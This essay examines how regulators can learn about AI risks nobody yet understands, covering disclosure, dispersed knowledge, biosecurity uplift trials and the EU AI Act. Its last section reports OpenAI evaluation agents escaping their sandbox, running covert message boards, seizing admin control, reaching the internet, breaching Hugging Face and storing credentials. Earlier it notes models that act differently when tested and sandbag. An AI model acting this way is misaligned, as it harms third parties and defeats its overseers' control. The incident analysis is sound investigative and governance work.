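# Shared ignorance in AI regulation: how regulators can learn about risks that nobody yet understands

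## What is shared ignorance, and how does it differ from secrecy?

Shared ignorance, in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), is a state in which neither the regulator, the regulated firm nor the public understands a risk well enough to manage it. Outsiders can easily confuse it with secrecy. Suppose a company tests a chatbot, finds that it occasionally advises users to stop taking their medicine, and releases it anyway without disclosing the result. Another company releases a chatbot with an equally dangerous fault, but never tested for it because nobody, at the company or elsewhere, had thought of that kind of failure. Customers and regulators don't know about either fault. An order to hand over documents would help regulators discover the first fault but not the second, because no record of the second exists.

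Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Developers train such a model by having a computer adjust a vast number of numerical settings in a neural network to fit a large body of data. They do not write out the model's behaviour line by line, and they find out what it can do largely by trying it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, which it uses to work through a task in many steps. Evaluating agents can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR later investigated the incident.

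### Four conditions and their remedies

A regulator may lack knowledge of an AI risk because someone is withholding information, several parties each hold part of it, nobody has yet answered a question that people are asking, or nobody has thought to ask.

Withheld knowledge consists of safety-relevant facts that a firm knows but chooses not to disclose. *When the Black Box Problem Becomes the Default Message*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a talk by the sociologist Alondra Nelson, gives as examples companies' internal monitoring logs and unpublished findings from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also includes the contents of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests, when companies publish them only on the day of release, leaving outsiders no time to object. The remedy is disclosure, since the firm already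 has the facts.

Knowledge can also be scattered without anyone hiding it. In the podcast conversation *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), Nelson talks about young people who died by suicide after using chatbots, and parents who have the chat logs. The developer has its own safety tests, and a doctor may have the patient's history. Each piece is of little use without the others, so the remedy is to pool them. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that quickly finds bugs in widely used software. *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it* (Edesess, 2026) describes how the company kept the model from the public but shared it with about 50 large technology firms so that they could find and fix the bugs.

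Open questions are ones that people can state but know they cannot answer. Alexandra Frye's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, lists several problems that developers already know about. Developers cannot reliably explain why a model made a particular decision. Models perform poorly when conditions differ from their training data, chatbots confidently make things up, and people change their behaviour around automated systems in ways that create new risks. Often nobody knows how badly these problems will affect a given product, and finding out takes research. Frye argues that a company that knows of such a problem has a duty to test for it and to watch for it after release.

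The remaining risks are failures that nobody has imagined. White and Lidskog (2021), two sociologists at Örebro University in Sweden, give an older example in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*. In 2014 researchers reported that they could fool image-recognition models by changing an image's pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. A company selling such a model some years earlier could have answered, in good faith, every question a regulator was likely to ask, and the weakness would not have come up. The remedy here is resilience, which means limiting the damage from any kind of failure and making it possible to recover. White and Lidskog likewise conclude that the settings in which people use AI need measures to contain harm, since unknown unknowns will always remain. For instance, a hospital can keep a way of working without its AI system, and a developer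 can release a product to a few users first. Frye, drawing on the business ethicist Daryl Koehn, adds that a company that caused a harm it could not foresee still owes its victims a fast repair, an honest account and fair compensation.

Disclosure rules cannot answer open questions or reveal unimagined failures, because disclosure only passes on facts that someone already has. If a question is open, a firm can truthfully report only that it does not know the answer. A regulator can learn from this where research is missing, but someone still has to find the answer by experiment. A firm cannot report even its ignorance of an unimagined failure, since whoever drafts the reporting form would have to name the failure in order to ask about it. A broad duty to hand over raw material, such as records of what a system did, can help a little, because an outsider may notice a pattern that nobody was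 looking for. In that case, the outsider's research produces knowledge that the firm did not have.

### Risk, uncertainty and what insiders know

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people can measure the probabilities reliably, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Economists now call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. A fire insurer faces risk, because it can calculate a premium from decades of records of burnt houses. A developer about to release a model unlike any earlier one faces Knightian uncertainty, because it has no comparable records and any figure for the chance of serious harm would rest mostly on somebody's judgement.

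In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Bronwyn Howell applies the distinction to AI law. She notes that regulated firms know far more about their activities than the officials who oversee them, but adds that with AI even insiders are still learning what their systems can do. Yet the European Union's AI Act and the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, both centre on risk management. Howell counted 767 instances of "risk" in the final text of the Act and 101 in the order. She found no mention of uncertainty in the order, and only mentions of legal uncertainty in the Act. She argues that the drafters assumed developers and deployers clearly understand the risks and can confidently choose measures against them. Firms must therefore name responsible individuals and document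 their risk management plans, all of which they can do while the product's effects remain uncertain.

The word counts are weak evidence. Lawmakers can leave room for surprises without using the word "uncertainty", and a firm with a legal duty to assess risks may run a test it would otherwise have skipped. But Howell's argument does not depend on the counts. In a longer report of October 2024, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, she describes two sources of uncertainty. Generative AI applications are complex and keep changing, and people use them in human systems whose mechanisms nobody fully understands either. So a firm could know its model thoroughly and still not foresee what happens when schools adopt it. Howell concludes that regulators cannot use risk management to prevent harms nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns.

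This is true almost by definition for unforeseeable harms. But it leaves open how many of the harms from AI are unforeseeable, which matters most for policy, and a rule that fails to prevent a harm may still limit it. Critics of heavy regulation are also not the only people who make this complaint. Braun and Zanotti (2026), in *Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty*, start from critical theory and also object to regulation that aims to tame "risk", which they trace to a Western quest for certainty.

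### Conscious and opaque ignorance

Howell writes as if lawmakers had overlooked uncertainty and might correct the mistake. White and Lidskog think ignorance is a regular part of every decision about how to regulate or study AI, and "not simply a deficit that needs to be overcome". They see three limits to what people can learn:

1. Nobody can find out everything about how a system will behave before its release. Testing takes time and money, and nobody can fully follow the workings of a trained neural network.
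2. New knowledge tends to bring new awareness of what is missing.
3. Some unknowns lie beyond anticipation altogether. People may discover them in retrospect, and the consequences will come as a surprise.

White and Lidskog wrote before ChatGPT, and many of their cases concern image recognition. Researchers have since learned to read some of what goes on inside a network, so the point about incomprehensible workings is a little less absolute. The point about time and money has probably become stronger, because an image classifier only sorts images, while people use a chatbot for homework, legal advice, programming and consolation, and no developer can test all of those uses in advance.

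The philosopher Torsten Wilholt's *On Knowing What One Does Not Know* (2020) resolves the apparent paradox that ignorance grows with knowledge. Wilholt separates conscious ignorance, which is what we know we do not know, from opaque ignorance, which is what we do not know we do not know. For example, climate researchers became aware that they could not say exactly how much cloud formation contributes to the world's climate. People in the Stone Age could not say either, so the researchers had not lost any knowledge. Only conscious ignorance had grown, and Wilholt counts that as progress.

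On his account, conscious ignorance is a set of questions, and it takes some work to acquire. A person is consciously ignorant about a question if she meets five conditions: she can state or at least understand the question, it has a correct answer, she does not know a correct answer, she believes she does not know one, and she believes one exists. Columbus asked how far it was from the Canary Islands to Japan, but he was not consciously ignorant about the question because he thought he knew the answer. The real distance was almost five times his estimate.

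Like Columbus, AI developers can be confident in a wrong answer, and a reassuring evaluation may be the reason. White and Lidskog retell a story from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose student tried to train a model to tell photographs with animals from photographs without. The model learned to detect the blurry backgrounds that photographers use to make their subject stand out. A high score on photographs of that type would have been very weak evidence that the model could recognise an animal.

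Opaque ignorance also varies in depth. Wilholt imagines an Aristotelian physicist who wrongly believes that a mayfly has four legs. He could discover his mistake by taking an interest in mayflies. It would be harder for him to discover that he does not know what force keeps the planets in their orbits, because in his physics heavenly bodies move in circles by nature, so the question makes no sense to him. Wilholt calls this second kind of ignorance "thoroughly opaque". The difference matters for AI because "nobody imagined it" can describe a failure that lay outside anyone's concepts or one that the people in charge may simply not have been interested enough to discover.

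Wilholt also explains why research can address open questions directly but unimagined failures only indirectly. Inquiry always pursues some question, so researchers can aim only at conscious ignorance. They may still find something they weren't looking for, as Röntgen did with X-rays. A question that resists every plausible answer for long enough can also lead scientists to develop new concepts, which let them ask questions they could not have asked before. An AI laboratory that studies known oddities in its models may well discover unknown ones, but no regulator can order it to do so by a given date.

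### The objection that companies manufacture ignorance

Some people in the industry describe their position in similar terms. "We are in a dilemma that can be called common ignorance," Fu Hongyu said on a panel at the Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference on 11 April 2026, according to a report in the South China Morning Post. A University of Hong Kong biography (2025) lists him as director of the AI Governance Center at the research institute of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that develops AI. Within three weeks, Edesess had quoted the remark with approval in a newspaper column, as part of an argument that governments should wait, watch and limit themselves to light oversight in close cooperation with industry. Fu may not have intended his remark to support leaving AI developers mostly alone.

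Alondra Nelson's work gives reasons for suspicion here. Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, speaks of "algorithmic agnotology", using the historian Robert Proctor's term for the strategic production of ignorance. In a lecture in Seattle, she compared AI companies with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which sowed doubt among the public, and charged that companies create asymmetries of knowledge that help them escape accountability, according to Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab’s Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI’s agnotology* (2025).

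The abstract for a later lecture, Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), contains the core of the objection. In it, Nelson separates epistemic uncertainty, which more research could reduce, from stochastic uncertainty, which is inherent, and says that AI companies blur the two. Chatbots illustrate the difference. They usually pick their words partly at random, so nobody can say exactly what one will write to a suicidal user tonight. But a company could test its chatbot to estimate how often it writes something dangerous to such users. If a regulator asks how often this happens and the company replies that the system is unpredictable, the company is presenting epistemic uncertainty as stochastic.

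In *Field Theory* (2026), an essay in the journal *Dædalus*, Nelson grants that machine-learning systems can produce outputs their developers did not anticipate. But she regards opacity as "a political and economic strategy" and attributes it to companies' decisions to deploy systems they do not fully understand, claims of trade secrecy, competition between companies and the lack of oversight. On this view, much of what looks like shared ignorance is either secrecy or neglect.

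It is hard to say how large a part. The tobacco comparison sets a high standard of evidence, because historians of that industry have an internal memo with the words "Doubt is our product". Nelson's Harvard lecture, according to its abstract, draws on company statements, media and scholarly literature. Such material can show that companies talk loosely about the unknowable, but it cannot easily show what they knew at the time. I think the objection is best read as a warning about the burden of proof, and it is persuasive as one. A company that pleads ignorance has an interest in being believed, so regulators should not accept the plea without investigating.

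Neglect also complicates the contrast between hiding a result and never imagining the test, because a company may have thought of a test, been able to afford it and preferred not to run it. *Knowing Better* (2024), by the philosopher Karyn Freedman, defines a related idea, motivated ignorance, as "an incentivized absence of knowledge", although it is concerned with members of dominant social groups and not with firms. A company that avoids a test has no result to disclose. In terms of the four conditions, it has left a question open. The remedy is still research, but a regulator may have to order the company to do it or to give someone else the access to do it. The *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2017) notes that in law ignorance can clear a person, but can also be what makes a person culpable.

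### Telling the two apart

No single piece of evidence shows whether ignorance is honest, but a regulator who hears "we could not have known" can ask some questions in order.

1. What, exactly, did the company not know? Wilholt's advice to think of ignorance as a set of questions is useful here. Fu's remark that nobody knows where the technology is going is too broad for anyone to check. "How often does this model give dangerous advice to users in distress?" is not.
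2. Had anyone stated the question before the harm occurred? Research papers, complaints from users and staff messages carry dates. If the question appears in none of them, the failure may really have been unimagined.
3. If someone had stated it, could the company have tested it at a reasonable cost, and did it? A result in the files means withheld knowledge. Pieces of an answer in several hands mean scattered knowledge. If no workable test existed, the question was open. If one existed and the company passed it up, the company chose not to know.
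4. What did the company do next? Wilholt suggests that people who point out ignorance in good faith want to move on towards knowledge, while an "ignorance-monger" is content to stop there. A company acting in good faith would pay for the missing study or give outside researchers access. It is a bad sign if it offers a rival explanation and makes no effort to check it, as the tobacco industry did when it promoted "sick building syndrome" to account for headaches in smoky offices.

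A regulator can also compare what a company tells different audiences. If the company assures customers that a product is safe but tells the regulator that nobody can know, at least one of the statements needs explaining. All these checks require access to internal records, so a regulator needs the power to compel disclosure even if the company turns out to have had nothing to disclose.

The use of chatbots for therapy and companionship is a good test case for these questions. In their conversation, Nelson calls such uses natural human behaviour, and Green says that we could probably have predicted them. Both reject the defence developers might offer, that they built a general assistant and did not imagine people would confide in it or grow attached to it. The record supports Nelson and Green, since by 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had described people confiding in ELIZA,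 his very simple chat program. Developers could therefore have looked into the question, but it does not follow that they could have foreseen how often such attachments would end in serious harm, or for which users. Because much looks predictable in hindsight, the dates on documents matter more than anyone's recollection.

Nelson would like AI to have something like the Human Genome Project's programme on ethical, legal and social implications, with wide discussion of likely uses before release. She does not claim that this would prevent every harm. Years of such discussion did not stop a Chinese researcher from editing human genomes. But she says the international community declared this wrong almost immediately because so many people had already discussed the issue, whereas after a suicide linked to a chatbot, people are still arguing about whether the chatbot was to blame.

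## Why does no single actor hold the knowledge needed to govern frontier AI?

People who argue about whether an AI system is dangerous usually have different parts of the evidence. A developer knows what data went into a model and what went wrong during training, but it doesn't know the school or laboratory where someone will later use it. The people in the laboratory know their own work but not how the model was trained.

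Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss the developer's side of this in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a review that governments launched after a summit on AI safety in 2023. Developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests to themselves, and they use models inside the company that are more capable than any the public can try. But information asymmetry, in which one party knows something relevant that another lacks, also runs the other way. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that companies further down the chain are better placed to understand the setting in which people use a system. At least seven parties hold part of the picture:

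| Party | What it sees that others do not | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, internal test results, unreleased models | How other firms' tools and customers will change the model's behaviour |
| Company deploying the model | Its own product, its users' requests and complaints | How the developer trained the model; faults the developer has not passed on |
| Cloud provider | How much computing power each customer uses, and when | Usually, what the customer is computing and why |
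| Independent evaluator | How models from several developers do on the same tests | Anything beyond the access and time it gets |
| Government, including security agencies | Secret intelligence about people who want to cause harm | Most training and usage records, unless a firm supplies them |
| Sector regulator | Injuries and failures across its own industry | The same model's behaviour in other industries |
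| User | What the system did in one real situation | Why it did so, and whether it happened to anyone else |

One company can fill several of these roles. Google develops models, sells products built on them and runs a cloud service, so it could in principle combine what a developer, a product company and a cloud provider each know. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produced, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and neither the developer nor any other company sees what they ask it.

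A sector regulator may see only some of the harm that AI causes in its field. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, reviews medical devices before sale and keeps a database of reports of harm from them. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), by early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, with about three-quarters in radiology and none using generative AI. If a general-purpose chatbot gives a patient misleading information about a drug, the agency may therefore never have a record of it.

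Governments can order companies to hand over documents, but they need staff who can interpret them. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the AI Act, had 125 employees in late 2025, including lawyers and economists. Gardhouse and colleagues put its base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000. Leading AI companies pay comparable staff in their European offices $241,000 to $422,000.

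### Who would know whether a model could help make a pathogen?

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help someone without laboratory training make a dangerous virus. It might start with the developer, which can test the model on thousands of biology questions. Models already do very well on such questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a test about fixing failed virology procedures on which the best model scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

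A developer cannot tell from a model's good answer whether a beginner could carry it out. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam gave novices more help than a rival model in planning the reconstruction of a virus. The trial covered one pathogen and took place entirely on paper. Reflection states that it did not capture laboratory skill, troubleshooting, access to materials or whether the plans would have worked. Developers also need knowledge from outside the company. To test whether its model could predict the outcomes of experiments, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, according to the company's account quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

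Biologists can test directly whether a novice can use AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. A co-author of one such trial wrote for METR (2026) that high test scores had left this unclear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which put 153 people with minimal experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to find out. About half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models as well as the internet, while the others had the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

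Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the group with AI got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished, the results are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based biology tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as those with only the internet. A developer who ran only this kind of test would think the model helps a would-be attacker a great deal, while a biologist who had seen only laboratory results would think it helps modestly.

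Biologists also disagree about what held the laboratory participants back. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who with their co-authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists risk relying on this barrier too much, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so their mistakes were part of the barrier.

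Security agencies may know things that these researchers don't, such as which groups have tried to make biological weapons and where they failed. Governments often classify such data, as Bengio and colleagues note. Outside researchers could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention by studying how much AI helps with real weapons, so they measure how much it helps with harmless substitutes. If an agency knew that a substitute was much harder or easier than the real task, it might not be free to tell them.

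The company that runs a chatbot can see who uses it and what they ask. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic made public in September 2026, in which scientists had used its chatbot Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the conversations. A laboratory trial would not have identified these scientists. But a chat log records only what somebody typed, so the company cannot learn from it what happened in the lab or be sure what the person intended.

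Firms that make DNA to order also hold some of the necessary knowledge, since they see which genetic sequences customers want to buy. Chan and colleagues call this a critical control point between a design on a computer and a physical organism. They warn that screening has often relied on similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI can help design sequences that look different.

Health authorities would see patients with an unfamiliar illness. They could learn a good deal about the disease from those patients but very little about whether a chatbot had played a part, and by then it would be too late to prevent the outbreak.

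### What would remain unknown if everyone shared

If all these parties gave all their information to a single office, it could do things that none of them can do now, such as checking suspicious chatbot questions against DNA orders. It would still have large gaps, because some facts about a model are not in anyone's files.

Some capabilities are discovered only after release, when other people modify a model or connect it to new tools. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates genetic sequences, designed its training data to leave out viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outside groups got some models to perform better at hacking than tests before release had shown, by adding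 scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan its work and use tools.

Evaluators also face models that behave differently when they detect a test, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. An artificial test can contain clues, such as an invented company or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. If a model responds to these clues by acting more carefully, the evaluator may learn little about how it will act in use. Models can also score below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a reassuring score alone whether the model is safe or recognised the test.

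Rost argues that disclosure cannot solve this problem, and contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a tool some US courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model whose maker keeps the method secret. If a court forced the company to reveal the method, anyone with statistical training could assess it. Full access to a frontier model yields billions or trillions of numbers, and the techniques for interpreting them still rest on major simplifications.

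Access to a model's weights still helps, because an evaluator can run the model under many different conditions and look for changes in its behaviour. But this is research, and it may not produce an answer. Biological risks are even harder to study, because the law requires harmless substitutes, which are another way a test can differ from real use.

Other effects arise only when many systems and people interact. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, and the resulting sales become data for the next round of predictions. An engineer could understand the algorithm perfectly and still not foresee where prices would go. Kolt and colleagues expect similar loops, and failures that spread from one system to another, as companies connect AI agents to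 financial markets and essential services. Much of their evidence comes from power grids, epidemics and finance, so it is better support for the possibility of such failures than for any estimate of how often AI agents will cause them. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models already underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault could appear across all these sectors at once.

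Models also change faster than people can study them. Participants in the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 had used models from mid-2025. By November, Rodriguez and colleagues could contrast the wrong advice from 2025 with correct advice from a 2026 model. The trial was careful and nobody had hidden anything, but newer models had surpassed the ones it tested. Reflection was still in the early stages of its own laboratory trials that month. Kolt and colleagues fear that by the time people properly understand what AI systems can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively.

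### Hayek's argument against collecting knowledge at the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a more general reason to doubt that one office could ever know enough. He wrote in 1945 that the knowledge a society runs on exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" that separate individuals possess. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this to AI law. To write the best possible rule for self-driving cars, lawmakers would need to know what the sensors and software can do, how people drive in each town, what the roads and weather are like, and how each person weighs safety against convenience.

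Dickinson allows that experts could in theory gather the technical facts. But he argues that the other knowledge needed to govern AI is often tacit, and that some of it doesn't exist until a person has to make a choice. For example, he didn't know how much fire insurance he wanted for his new house until he had to buy some. He concludes that no legislature can collect this kind of knowledge, no matter how advanced its AI is. In his view, a statute turns lawmakers' guesses into rules, and anyone who tries something else is punished. He would leave AI mostly to the general law of injury, contract and fraud, which judges adapt case by case while companies and customers experiment.

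Prices can put local knowledge to use without anyone collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. Competition between AI companies can work similarly. If a chatbot explains algebra badly, students switch to another and the company notices, without any official having to find out what each student needed.

But prices reflect only what buyers and sellers care about. If someone pays for a subscription and asks how to grow a virus, neither side of the transaction represents the people the virus might infect. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The price of the product does not account for the harm to the victims. Competition may make such harms more likely, since a developer that delays a release to run more tests can lose customers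 to one that doesn't.

Dickinson relies on courts as well as markets, and a lawsuit can make a company pay for harm to outsiders. Lawsuits work best when victims can show what injured them and the company can afford to compensate them. With AI, it is often hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and several companies may share responsibility. A court could do little more than assign blame after an epidemic.

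Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger against some AI rules than against others. A ministry that told every school how to use chatbots would need the kind of local knowledge that it cannot get. But whether a model raises a novice's chances of making a virus is a technical question, which Hong and colleagues could investigate without knowing anybody's preferences. Dickinson would answer that technical questions can stay open too, and he points out that scientists still disagree about moderate drinking after a century of interest in the subject. This is a fair warning against false confidence, though governments were able to ban drunk driving without settling that question.

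### Many hands in the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties among the companies in the AI supply chain and expects them to pass information to one another. Model providers develop general-purpose models, system providers build applications, often on someone else's model, and deployers use the applications. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents create a "many-hands problem" for this arrangement, because so many parties shape what an agent does that none of them has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them.

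Suppose a company adapts a general-purpose agent to sort university applications, a use that can count as high-risk under the Act. The model's developer has tested it, but not with this software or these applicants. The company relies on the developer's account of the model's limits, and the university relies on the company's instructions. The agent reads exam certificates with a tool from another firm. If an update to that tool causes the agent to misread foreign grades, the error may go unnoticed even if everyone has done what the law requires.

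More testing by the developer would help only up to a point, because some risks arise only from a particular combination of tools and surroundings. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude did poorly at first, but an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system then gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish, and lost more than $1,000.

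An amendment the EU adopted in June 2026 deals with part of the problem. A company that turns another firm's system into a high-risk one now legally becomes its provider. The original firm must give that company technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. But the original firm escapes these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use, and many firms may well add this to their terms. The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so there is no evidence yet of how well this sharing of information and access works.

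Toolmakers are a harder case, because the Act treats them as neither model providers nor system providers. The Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from them, and the AI Office may draft voluntary template terms for those contracts. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body should start by pooling the information it already collects under the Act. Officials might then notice that agents from several companies had failed in the same week, after an update to the same tool, but they would still have to ask the toolmaker what the update had changed.

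## What happens when a developer is surprised by its own system?

OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each task is to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it kept the agents in a closed computing environment with no direct internet access. The agents got out and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. By the time OpenAI realised this on 20 July, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and told the public. It had also contacted the FBI, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

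### Who knew what, and when

The agents' misbehaviour goes back to the spring. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a missing file. It left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents for the file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation. Others found the note and left their own, until they were using the store as a message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission. At about that time, an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access.

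On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store, and this time responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the message board, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

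Knowledge can be scattered even within a single company. One team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, and responders had seen it again in June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not know about it or understand its significance.

Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced the incident on 16 July. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that the company knew an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible but not which model powered it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe.

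Two days later, OpenAI discovered a separate problem. Agents had worked their way into its own research systems, where a monitoring tool detected unusual activity and raised an alert. Investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It also told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the cancelled credentials his favourite detail. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

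So OpenAI discovered its part in the attack through an alert about other activity that, by its own account, had not contributed to the breach at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had no reason to look. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, points out that OpenAI could in principle have kept quiet and let the attack pass as the work of an unidentified intruder. But Hugging Face's records included one of OpenAI's server names, so this might not have worked for long.

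Hugging Face may never know the full extent of the damage. The agents ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with the software it distributes or copied databases in bulk. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this finding covers only the logs the company examined and does not rule out that other data left its systems.

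### How the public account changed

OpenAI called its announcement preliminary. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. OpenAI added seven bullet points of corrections and news on 28 July. Hugging Face then published a detailed technical report, and Forlini (2026) contrasted the two disclosures in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. On 5 August OpenAI staff presented a much fuller timeline at Black Hat, a security conference.

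Two long reports followed on 26 August, by which time several parts of the story had changed. OpenAI wrote one of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came from METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety.

| Subject | Early account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 21 July: a "pre-release model" | 28 July: a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
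| Other services | 21 July: no mention of any | 28 July: agents had also used accounts on four other services |
| Start of the misbehaviour | Late July: press reports gave 9 July | August: agents had used message boards since May |
| How OpenAI found out | 21 July: its security team discovered the activity internally | 26 August: an alert about separate activity, six days after the breach ended |
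| Motive | 21 July: to get the test solutions | 26 August: mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, according to Wijk and colleagues |

A regulator relying on the 21 July account would have thought that the problem was new and that the agents were seeking the answers. OpenAI may well have believed the same. Platformer stresses that nobody had required the company to publish this much detail, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

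### Six days at OpenAI

The evidence for a better explanation was in OpenAI's transcripts of what each agent had done. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A regulator with a legal right to these files would have received more text than anyone could read in a reasonable time. Someone had to work out what the transcripts showed, and OpenAI let outsiders try while its own investigation was still going on.

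Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the evaluation had contributed to the misbehaviour. By agreement, the investigation was meant to cover 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards.

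OpenAI had planned for a single visit. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a poor guide to how many agents stayed out of the attack. The investigators noted the limits of the data in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back. It also provided a broader set of transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. In the end, the investigators had about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. They also had the contents of the main message board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

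They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used the board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the attack was under way, a few of the agents active on the board declined to take part, but over 90% quickly joined, even though their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

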